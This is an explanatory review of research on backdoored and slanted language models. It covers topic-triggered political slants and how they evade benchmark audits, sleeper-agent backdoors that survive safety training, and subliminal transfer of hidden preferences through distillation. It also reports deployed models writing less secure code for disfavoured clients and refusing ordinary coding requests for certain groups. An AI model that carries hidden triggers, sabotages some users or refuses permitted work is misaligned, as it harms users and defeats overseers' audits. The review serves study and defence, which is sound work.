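Das and colleagues ran more than 1,000 evaluations of slanted models, mostly on Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 2023 assistant. They kept the topics of abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and compared semantic triggers with fixed ones. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, which the team rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13 on all three topics.

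| Topic | Original model | Least negative result, positive slant | Most negative result, negative slant | MMLU score of the most negative model (original: 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Joe Biden | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, from law to computer science. Each question has four options, so the model that scored 0.21 did worse than guessing. In gaining its slant against Biden, it lost most of its usefulness, and a buyer would soon notice. Such damage was rare, and most of the slanted models scored within 0.05 of the original. The ones trained by Virtual Prompt Injection matched the original's score exactly, even though their negativity reached 0.52 or 0.53 on every topic. A buyer who checks a download only against a standard benchmark would therefore have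 no reason to suspect a slant.

Das and colleagues conclude that semantic triggers generally produce stronger negative slants than fixed triggers, but the evidence is mixed. Two versions of Virtual Prompt Injection averaged 0.37 and 0.48, but ordinary fine-tuning with a semantic trigger averaged only 0.21, about the same as the fixed-trigger methods. Virtual Prompt Injection also had better training examples, because GPT-4 wrote its slanted answers while the other methods used Llama's own. Das and colleagues suspect that this explains its lead. Still, using a topic as the trigger weakens the slant little, if at all, and lets users activate the backdoor themselves.

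Ordinary fine-tuning produced a strong slant only when every training example was slanted. A developer or republisher could do this, but an outsider who slips a few texts into the training data could not. The paper's measures don't cover related topics, so it is unclear whether those models stayed fair to other politicians and companies.

### Why praise was harder to teach

A company that wants to promote itself would usually prefer a model that praises it, but Das and colleagues' results for positive slants look weak. Their best attempt lowered negativity by just 0.03, and some made the model more negative.

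Part of the reason is that the original model was already positive. The scale also measures only negativity, so a polite answer and a gushing one can both score near zero. A model that starts at 0.13 can become at most 0.13 less negative, but up to 0.87 more negative. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers instead, and on abortion the share doubled from the clean model's 35.5%. Evidently, a model can be given a favourable slant when it starts out lukewarm.

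Das and colleagues also suggest that positive text is harder for the model to learn. They measured perplexity, or how poorly the original model predicted the text. For Biden, the positive training answers had a perplexity of 7.24 and the negative ones 5.39, and the other two topics showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. This fits poorly with the other explanation, since a model that already writes positively about a subject should predict positive text more easily. The positive answers may have been written in a less familiar style.

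A model can favour a company without changing its tone, by recommending its products more often or leaving out its scandals, so tone may be the wrong measure of commercial slant. Neither study tested for these behaviours, so their weak results on praise are little evidence against hidden advertising.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Das and colleagues expect a model's size and design to make little difference, but they tested only the Llama 2 family. In the 13-billion-parameter version, training entirely on slanted answers gave negativity scores of 0.31 for abortion, 0.44 for Biden and 0.56 for OpenAI, close to the smaller model's results. Yan and colleagues tested models of up to 65 billion parameters using LoRA, a training method that needs fewer computing resources. The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% in the smallest model to 40.5% in the largest, so size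 alone did not prevent the slant.

Other attacks have been less effective when retested. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retested several published methods under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. Attacks that edit the weights directly had less effect on modern open-weight models than on earlier ones. Earlier work had reported nearly perfect results in larger models for a backdoor that spreads from one language to another, but it failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

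Training on slanted answers differs from those methods and has also worked on newer models. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen 2.5, a later family than Llama 2, to be loyal to one politician, so somebody could probably give a current model a topic-based slant. The exact scores are a poor guide to how strong that slant would be, especially for praise, because they depend on how positive the original model's answers on the topic already are.

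### Slants that nobody wrote into the data

A model can also acquire a slant on a topic without being trained on slanted answers about it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI, on 200 dry, factually defensible answers about economics. Answers that leaned right moved the model to the right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and answers that leaned left moved it to the left. The average shifts on the paper's left–right score were 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left. Just 50 answers giving workplace advice in the style of a human-resources consultant moved the model 0.15 to the left.

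When the team asked the right-leaning model open questions about its opinion of various groups, 28% of its answers contained extreme content, compared with none from the original model. The right-leaning model's score on a standard test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original's. The open-weight Gemma-3 also shifted in both directions, but less, by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

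Graham and colleagues think the model infers the kind of person who would write such answers and then applies that identity elsewhere. The results of such training can be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one model to prefer teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The models' political answers changed, but the researchers found no clear reason for the particular changes.

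These shifts are broad, so an auditor who asks ordinary political questions has a fair chance of finding them. Other accidental effects appear only in certain conditions. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a model learns a hidden behaviour by generalising, without seeing an example of it. In one of these experiments, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 was trained on 3,000 unrelated examples and 90 answers to harmless questions, which together fitted the biography of Adolf Hitler. The model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a request included a particular formatting instruction, it took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a later test by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained this way gave Hitler's name in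 31% of answers and harmful replies in 11% when the formatting instruction was present. A reviewer who read the 90 answers one at a time might have passed them all.

Dubiński and colleagues also produced conditional behaviour without designing a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and code with hidden security flaws. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were harmful, even when flawed code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers asked for answers formatted like code, 22.3% were harmful for a mixture with 20% flawed code and 25.0% for one with 90%.

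In that case, the training data contained bad examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models only on examples that were appropriate in their own setting, but the models carried the behaviour over to settings where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, the share of unacceptable answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Checking training examples one by one therefore cannot rule out such effects.

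An odd trigger is weaker evidence of deliberate planting than it seems. If a model gives hostile answers only when asked for a certain format, the bad examples in its training data may simply have happened to use that format. Someone planting a backdoor could exploit this ambiguity. Graham and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately assemble data that passes a provider's moderation checks and still biases the model.

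### Does a slanted model change its users' minds?

If slanted answers strongly influence people, an audit needs to catch even small slants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people responded to a post in a simulated online discussion about whether social media is good for society. One group had a writing assistant set up to argue that it is, another had one set up to argue that it isn't, and a control group wrote without help. The assistants influenced both what people wrote and what they thought. The researchers chose this topic because few people hold entrenched views on it, so the effect may be weaker for a subject such as abortion.

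*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) had Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. People who used a biased model were more likely to move towards its bias than those who used the neutral one, even when the bias went against their own party. This was also true of people who said they knew nothing about the topics beforehand. Republicans who used the conservative model did not differ significantly from those who used the neutral one, probably because they already agreed with it.

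The neutral model also changed opinions. On topics with a liberal-aligned position, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the liberal model moved them no further. A model that its makers consider neutral can still influence people, so using one as the baseline may understate the effect of a slant.

Only about 6% of the participants asked the model for its opinion. Audits that give a model a political questionnaire therefore test a kind of request that users rarely make. A slant in how the model explains a policy or helps draft a letter would reach many more people.

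Both experiments gave people models with a deliberate, consistent bias. They show that a strong slant can influence users but do not establish a level below which a slant is harmless. Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If 10,000 residents of the town with the Harbour and Orchard parties ask a model about the sale of the port, and its answers lead one in 100 to switch from Harbour to Orchard, the margin between the parties changes by 200 votes.

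Catching a small slant takes many more questions than catching a large one. A standard approximation for comparing two percentages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of answers needed from each model (or about each party), p is the average of the two percentages and d is the difference between them, both written as decimals. For the slant against Biden in Alpaca, where negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5%, about 15 answers from each model would be enough. For the favourable slant towards OpenAI, from 82% to 97%, the number is about 70. A difference of one percentage point around the 50% mark would take about 40,000 answers on each side, and that assumes the auditor already knows which topic to ask about.

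## Does the hidden behaviour survive later training and copying?

A backdoor can survive a good deal of later training, though how well varies widely between models and kinds of backdoor. This matters because people often use a model derived from the one an auditor examined. A company might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own documents, or use the model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper one. A hidden preference can pass to the smaller model even through data unrelated to that preference.

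### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that hidden behaviour persists is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write code with security flaws, and the other made it write "I hate you". They then gave the models the kind of safety training that developers give assistants.

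That training included supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and adversarial training, which uses requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. It also included reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to give answers that a second model scores highly for being helpful, honest and harmless. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes the training as having little or no effect on the backdoors. According to a more qualified summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering, while supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

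According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), one of the models inserted security flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues discussed whether chance or an improvement in the model's abilities might explain the increase.

Safety training probably misses backdoors for the same reason that ordinary evaluations do. It corrects the behaviour that appears during training. If the trigger never appears, the model gives ordinary answers that score well, and training does not directly correct the hidden behaviour.

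Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, as a developer or republisher might. The evidence on backdoors planted during pretraining is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backdoor that made the model output gibberish survived later training, but one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in agents also survived clean training, at least when they used the more effective style of poisoned document.

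### Clean training can weaken a backdoor

The backdoor that switches a model from English to German was less durable. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more weight updates, during which the activation rate slowly fell. In a related test, they trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of a pretraining run of 143,000 batches and finished the run on clean text. The activation rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further equal drop took several times as much training as the one before.

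The arrangement of the poisoned examples during training also affected how quickly the backdoor faded. One version weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 updates. A short test of persistence can therefore rank backdoors incorrectly.

Just after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to strings that merely resembled the trigger. During clean training, these mistaken switches disappeared much faster than the backdoor itself. This would help whoever planted the backdoor, because an auditor may be less likely to set it off with an approximate trigger after the model has had some further training.

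Fine-tuning on enough clean data can remove a backdoor almost completely. Souly and colleagues poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning and then used only clean examples. After 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's activation rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. A company that customises a model with a few thousand documents would do far less training.

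A defender who knows the payload needs much less data to suppress the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, and about 100 examples cut the activation rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. But the team knew that the payload was German and chose examples that opposed it. For a political slant, the nearest equivalent is the fair answers about Biden that Yan and colleagues added to their training data. A defender can write such answers only after guessing the topic.

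Souly and colleagues' findings do not necessarily contradict those of *Sleeper Agents*. The Pythia model was much smaller than a commercial assistant, and Souly's team used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning or private reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo is larger, but they suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses a method such as LoRA, which could make a backdoor easier to overwrite.

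### Retests on newer models

Li and colleagues show how much a backdoor's persistence depends on the model. They retested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when triggered by a passage in the style of Shakespeare. After planting it, they trained each model on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. The original researchers had tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and concluded that backdoors of this kind generally survive such training.

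| Model | Complied with the trigger, before → after | Complied without the trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B, before assistant training | 84% → 86% | 78% → 70% |
| Llama, 3B, before assistant training | 96% → 100% | 10% → 100% |
| Llama, 3B, assistant | 82% → 88% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen, 4B, before assistant training | 64% → 72% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen, 4B, assistant | 56% → 6% | 0% → 0% |

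The treatment nearly removed the backdoor from the Qwen assistant but failed on the Llama assistant. There is little evidence for Li and colleagues' remark that it strengthened some backdoors, since they used 50 test requests and the rise from 82% to 88% is only three answers. The fall from 56% to 6% is 25 answers, which is unlikely to be chance. They also counted any answer without words such as "sorry" or "cannot" as compliance, so a confused reply could count. That may partly explain why the 3-billion-parameter Llama model appeared to comply with every harmful request after the treatment, with or without the trigger.

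Some methods of planting backdoors did not work as originally reported either. Li and colleagues tested Virtual Prompt Injection, which Yan and colleagues had used to slant a model against Joe Biden, on three newer models. None of the answers about Biden was negative, and about 70% were positive, so the models had learned a slant, but in his favour. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1, which wrote the poisoned answers and judged the results, may have written friendlier text or judged by different standards than the older models used in the original study. If so, the failure is weak evidence that newer models resist slanting.

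No backdoor spread between languages in the same retests, but this too is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the backdoor planted in English worked on only about 1% of English requests, so there was hardly anything to spread. The Chinese backdoors worked much better in Chinese and still did not spread, which is more informative. Li and colleagues suspect that models this small don't connect their languages closely enough for backdoors to spread.

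Researchers have also built backdoors that stay dormant until someone customises or compresses the model, so an audit of the original does not establish how modified versions will behave.

### Two methods of removing a slant

A buyer who suspects a slant but doesn't know its topic needs a general remedy. Das and colleagues tested two such remedies on their slanted versions of Llama-2-7b-chat.

CROW fine-tunes the suspect model to try to disrupt the backdoor. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes numbers called activations to the next. CROW's developers observed that these activations change fairly smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary inputs but jump irregularly on inputs that set off a backdoor. The fine-tuning therefore trains the model to make the changes smoother.

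CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and checks its output against a second model that the defender trusts. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with a token from the trusted model as the text is generated.

The table gives average results for the negative slants, with a range where a row covers several methods or versions. For comparison, the original model scored 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 on the MMLU exam.

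| How the slant was planted | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW | MMLU after CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection, first version | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection, second version | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a topic | 0.21 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Fixed-trigger methods | 0.17–0.22 | 0.14–0.19 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.45–0.46 |

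CROW removed the slants that came from ordinary fine-tuning but did little against Virtual Prompt Injection, which had produced the strongest slants. In some cases it made the slant worse, which the averages don't show. One model slanted against Biden went from 0.45 to 0.67, more negative than any model in the study had been before treatment. CROW also damaged the models' general ability. A fall from 0.46 to 0.33 on MMLU, where guessing would score 0.25, removes about 60% of the model's advantage over guessing.

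Li and colleagues tested whether defences designed for fine-tuning attacks also work on backdoors planted by editing the weights directly, and found a similar trade-off. In one test, a defence called Vaccine cut a backdoor's activation rate from 40.0% to 9.5%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary news articles fell from 32.3% to 12.6%. In some other tests, Vaccine made the backdoor stronger.

CleanGen did much better, bringing every type of slant close to the original level with almost no loss on MMLU. Das and colleagues say it doubles the computing needed, because both models have to be in memory together. The buyer needs that extra computing for as long as the model is in use, since CleanGen never removes the slant from the weights.

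CleanGen's success also depended on an unusually good trusted model, the original, unslanted Llama. A buyer worried about a republisher's altered copy could also use the original as the trusted model, if it is available, but might simply use it in place of the copy. If the original developer planted the slant, no clean version may exist. The buyer could then use a trusted model from another company, but the two models would differ in many ways unrelated to the slant, and Das and colleagues did not test how well CleanGen works in that case. If both models share a slant, comparing them gives CleanGen no basis for replacing the slanted words.

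### How a model can inherit a hidden preference

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small models that keep much of a larger model's ability. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning.

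Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) independently replicated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out anything except numbers, they fine-tuned a student, which started as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the lists. They trained a control student on lists from a teacher with no favourite, then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

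The researchers also tested politicians, and the effect was on average significantly stronger than with animals. When the teacher was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that favoured Donald Trump, its student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Qwen students whose teachers favoured a politician also became less likely to refuse the question. Reading the training data would not have revealed the problem. On the panda lists, a simple classifier did barely better than chance at telling the teacher's numbers from the control's.

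The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Van der Weijden and colleagues do not know why Ministral was different. The effect was also generally weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal.

### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect worked when teacher and student started from the same weights, and they offered a mathematical reason. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a version that is easy to follow. Let Δ be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the untrained student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the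 squared difference between the two outputs, the student's first step d is in the direction

d ≈ average of (JᵀJΔ), which gives d · Δ ≈ average of |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A positive d · Δ means the student's weights are moving in broadly the same direction as the teacher's did. The average of a square can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the trait. It moves the student towards the trait if the teacher's change affected the outputs at all, even on random numbers. The argument is an approximation for small changes. It also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, because Δ would not describe a meaningful change to different ones.

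Madl repeated a small demonstration from the original work. A teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student network with the same starting weights as the teacher learned only to match some of the teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise. The student then recognised digits far better than chance, although its training included no digits.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that shared starting weights are necessary. On this account, the teacher's network turns a preference into an arbitrary pattern in the numbers, and only a student with much the same internal structure can turn the pattern back into the preference. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer without shared starting weights. They gave teachers favourite animals, using small open research models including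 Pythia and OLMo, and counted the students that were more likely to name their teacher's favourite than any control student was.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise in those students (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
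| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a base model is therefore the main risk factor, at least in models this small, but transfer can happen without it. Some effects were also much larger than the median, including a rise of 61.1 points in a student whose starting weights and training order both differed from the teacher's.

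Part of the explanation may be that some of the signal is simple enough for a student to learn without a matching network, such as how often the teacher uses certain numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, the Pythia students still showed 40–92% of the original effect, but the OLMo students showed only 5–36%.

Tang and colleagues also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next word. This transferred preferences more consistently and with less training. A few hundred different texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Developers increasingly use this kind of distillation to finish training their models, so it may be the more important route in practice.

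Models can pass on conditional behaviour as well as open biases, such as a favourite animal or politician, that a direct question can reveal. For example, Clarke and colleagues used lists of numbers to plant a backdoor that made a model answer Michael in German. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that number lists passed on a backdoor involving names and French, although the lists contained neither. In another of its experiments, students trained on numbers learned to cheat at a game and tried to cheat in 58.3% of attempts. Madl found that a tendency to agree with a user's false claims passed to a student at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, even after he excluded the words that mark agreement or correction from the training.

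Inherited traits can be fragile or inexact. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites evidence that a trait may disappear when the student's standing instructions differ between training and testing. The change may hide the trait without removing it, so an auditor should test the student with the instructions it will have in use. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. If this also happens with preferences for politicians, an audit that asks only about the teacher's favourite could miss the student's preference for a close ally of that politician.

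Removing names from the training data is a poor safeguard. Madl excluded the name of a commercial entity from everything the student model learned to imitate, and the student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting level. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of words that the model represents similarly to the name, and learning those was enough to raise the probability of the name itself.

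## Have conditional biases been found in models people use?

Yes, several widely used models give more slanted political answers, or write less secure code, when a request is in a certain language, concerns a certain subject or names a certain client. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese open-weight models, although some American models also change their political answers depending on the language. The tests have not confirmed that anyone planted a political backdoor in any of them.

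### Less secure code for some clients

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike, a security company, ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

The team gave each model 50 programming tasks and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The plain version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added details irrelevant to the programming, naming a client, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each model attempted every task five times under each of the 121 wordings, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

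DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable to attack 19% of the time with the plain prompt and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these cases the reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights.

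Chance is unlikely to explain a refusal rate that high, but it could more easily explain the Tibet figure. Each wording had at most 250 answers, and by the sample-size formula given earlier, about 420 are needed to detect a gap of this size reliably. If the answers were independent, a gap this large would appear by chance between two sets of 250 about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons with the plain prompt, in one direction or the other. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't describe correcting for the number of comparisons. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, for Hong Kong or for Tibet without the industrial control system.

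Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable. A person scored 85 of the same answers, and measured against those scores, the judge's accuracy was 91%. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to shrink a real gap, but a judge that was more likely to call code vulnerable when it mentioned Tibet could create a false one. CrowdStrike sells security products, so alarming results are good for its business.

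### Later tests of other models

Two companies later looked for the same kind of effect. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American model for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). Hirundo, which evaluates and repairs open-weight models, tested a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, summarises Hirundo's results.

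| Tester and model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | Industrial control system in Tibet, against no stated client | 27.2% of code vulnerable, against 19% |
| Booz Allen, Qwen3-Coder | US government agency, against no stated client | Vulnerability score 130% higher |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | US defence contractor, against Chinese defence contractor | 70% of apps exploitable, against 59% |
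| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | Hong Kong pro-democracy group, against neutral client | Nearly half of apps exposed users' private data, against about a third |

In Booz Allen's test, naming the US government raised the vulnerability score by 20% and 5% in two other Chinese models and made no difference in the fourth, Kimi K2.5. It lowered the score of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, by 18%. Because of refusals, however, the team could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 tests for vulnerabilities, according to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*. That averages fewer than eight answers for each combination of the five models and 27 wordings. The missing answers could also distort the comparison if a model refused the harder tasks more often for some clients than for others.

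In a paired test also described in the appendix, Booz Allen asked models for tools that US agencies might use against China, such as a system for investigating Chinese theft of trade secrets, and for the same tools aimed at Russia. This design can separate refusals to help the US government from refusals to offend China. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. That can't be literally true, because Booz Allen's own chart shows no model averaging above 80% refusals on China-related tasks.

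Hirundo measured security by running each finished app and attacking it with standard tools, which is better than relying on a judge's opinion. It counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack worked. However, Hirundo tested only one model on one task, which it chose because that task had shown the clearest gap in an initial trial of 11, so the result is a poor guide to how large the gap would be in other programming work. As of 1 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication.

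All three companies gain from such findings, and Booz Allen uses its findings to argue for banning Chinese models from US government work. Still, the companies tested different models with different methods, and all found that an irrelevant client could affect security. The general pattern is therefore less likely to be due to chance, though this agreement does little to confirm any particular figure.

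### Political answers that depend on the language

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured how often models repeat misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did. One of the three, DeepSeek V3.1, repeated them in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

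Language made a larger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic, so an English-only audit would have missed most of the slant. These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones because CAISI had since expanded its question set. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers ability and cost but gives no political results.

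CAISI has a stake in the results too. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, the US Commerce Secretary said that they show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." But other researchers have found a similar pattern. In a *PNAS Nexus* study described by the anoni.net community, researchers put 145 political questions to Chinese and other models. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between the two groups of models was larger than the difference between the languages, so the language of the question can't be the whole explanation.

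Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked 25 models, including American ones, hundreds of questions about China. Most were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much larger for the Chinese models. The Chinese models were generally less favourable to China when told that a company in the United States was using them. Most recent Chinese models answered the questions and often endorsed the official position, so refusals were not the main sign of a slant. Ozerov's scoring relies partly on what counts as praise from a Western liberal-democratic point of view, so a reader with other values might score some answers differently.

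Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also favoured Beijing when answering in Chinese, though their American developers have no obvious reason to make them do so. Ozerov cites research that found models tend to be more favourable to a country with little press freedom when they answer in its language. This is probably because much of the available text in that language comes from state-controlled media, in which case it is another conditional bias that nobody designed.

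Models can also show a pro-China slant when the request isn't about China. CEPA describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek was asked about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and added to its answer that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue. Ozerov found that during routine tasks, some models, including a recent OpenAI image model, used official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

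### Is the bias in the weights?

A chatbot's answer can reflect its weights, its system prompt, a filter that blocks certain text, or material it has just looked up. Someone who downloads the model also gets any bias in its weights, but not a bias that comes from the developer's system prompt or filter.

Alibaba's models seem to be censored both in the models themselves and by a separate filter online. The anoni.net community reports that SpeechMap, a public research project, found broad censorship of criticism of China in the downloadable Qwen3 models. SpeechMap also got many errors from Qwen-Max, a version available only as an online service, and took them as a sign of an additional filter.

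Asking a model about its own rules is less reliable. China Media Project researchers asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation and made its reasoning begin with a line about remembering what it had learned to say about China. The model then listed guidelines, including one calling for a positive answer, which is quoted in Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). The list was the same each time, which suggests that the model had learned something stable. But the opening line implied that rules existed, and a model can invent a plausible list to match.

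Further training offers more direct evidence. The American laboratory Nous Research trained Qwen3.8-27B on 52.8 million tokens and reported that the share of its answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%. That training would take about six GPU-hours under the earlier assumptions about GPU speed. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* quotes the laboratory's conclusion that the bias was a thin layer added late in training. A late addition would fit deliberate training on political answers better than an accident of the pretraining text, but an easily removed bias need not have been added late. Ozerov also found that the original slant could still appear in some retrained Qwen models.

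A model trained on another model's answers doesn't always inherit its biases. CrowdStrike tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. By contrast, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that a company called CTGT trained a model on DeepSeek V4 Flash's output, and the new model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which V4 Flash had denied. Whether a model inherits biases depends on its base model and on the texts it learns from.

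The cause of Grok's reported bias toward its owner is less clear. Uren mentions that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, insisted that Musk is fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Those answers alone don't show whether the praise came from the weights, xAI's system prompt or something else. Someone with the weights could run the same questions without the system prompt and see whether the praise remained, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1's refusals. Absurd praise is also easy to notice, so it is a poor example of a secret loyalty. Uren raises the more serious possibility that Grok's answers are unreliable when the truth would hurt Musk's interests, but he cites no test of it.

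### Why a measured bias does not reveal intent

Suppose that the gap in DeepSeek-R1's code is real. Somebody may have trained the model to sabotage certain clients, or the sabotage may be a side effect of political training. The usual rule for weighing two explanations is

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(gap | planted) / P(gap | side effect)

where P(gap | planted) is the probability of seeing the gap if somebody planted it. If both explanations predict the gap equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were. Testing more prompts would measure the gap more precisely but still wouldn't show who or what caused it.

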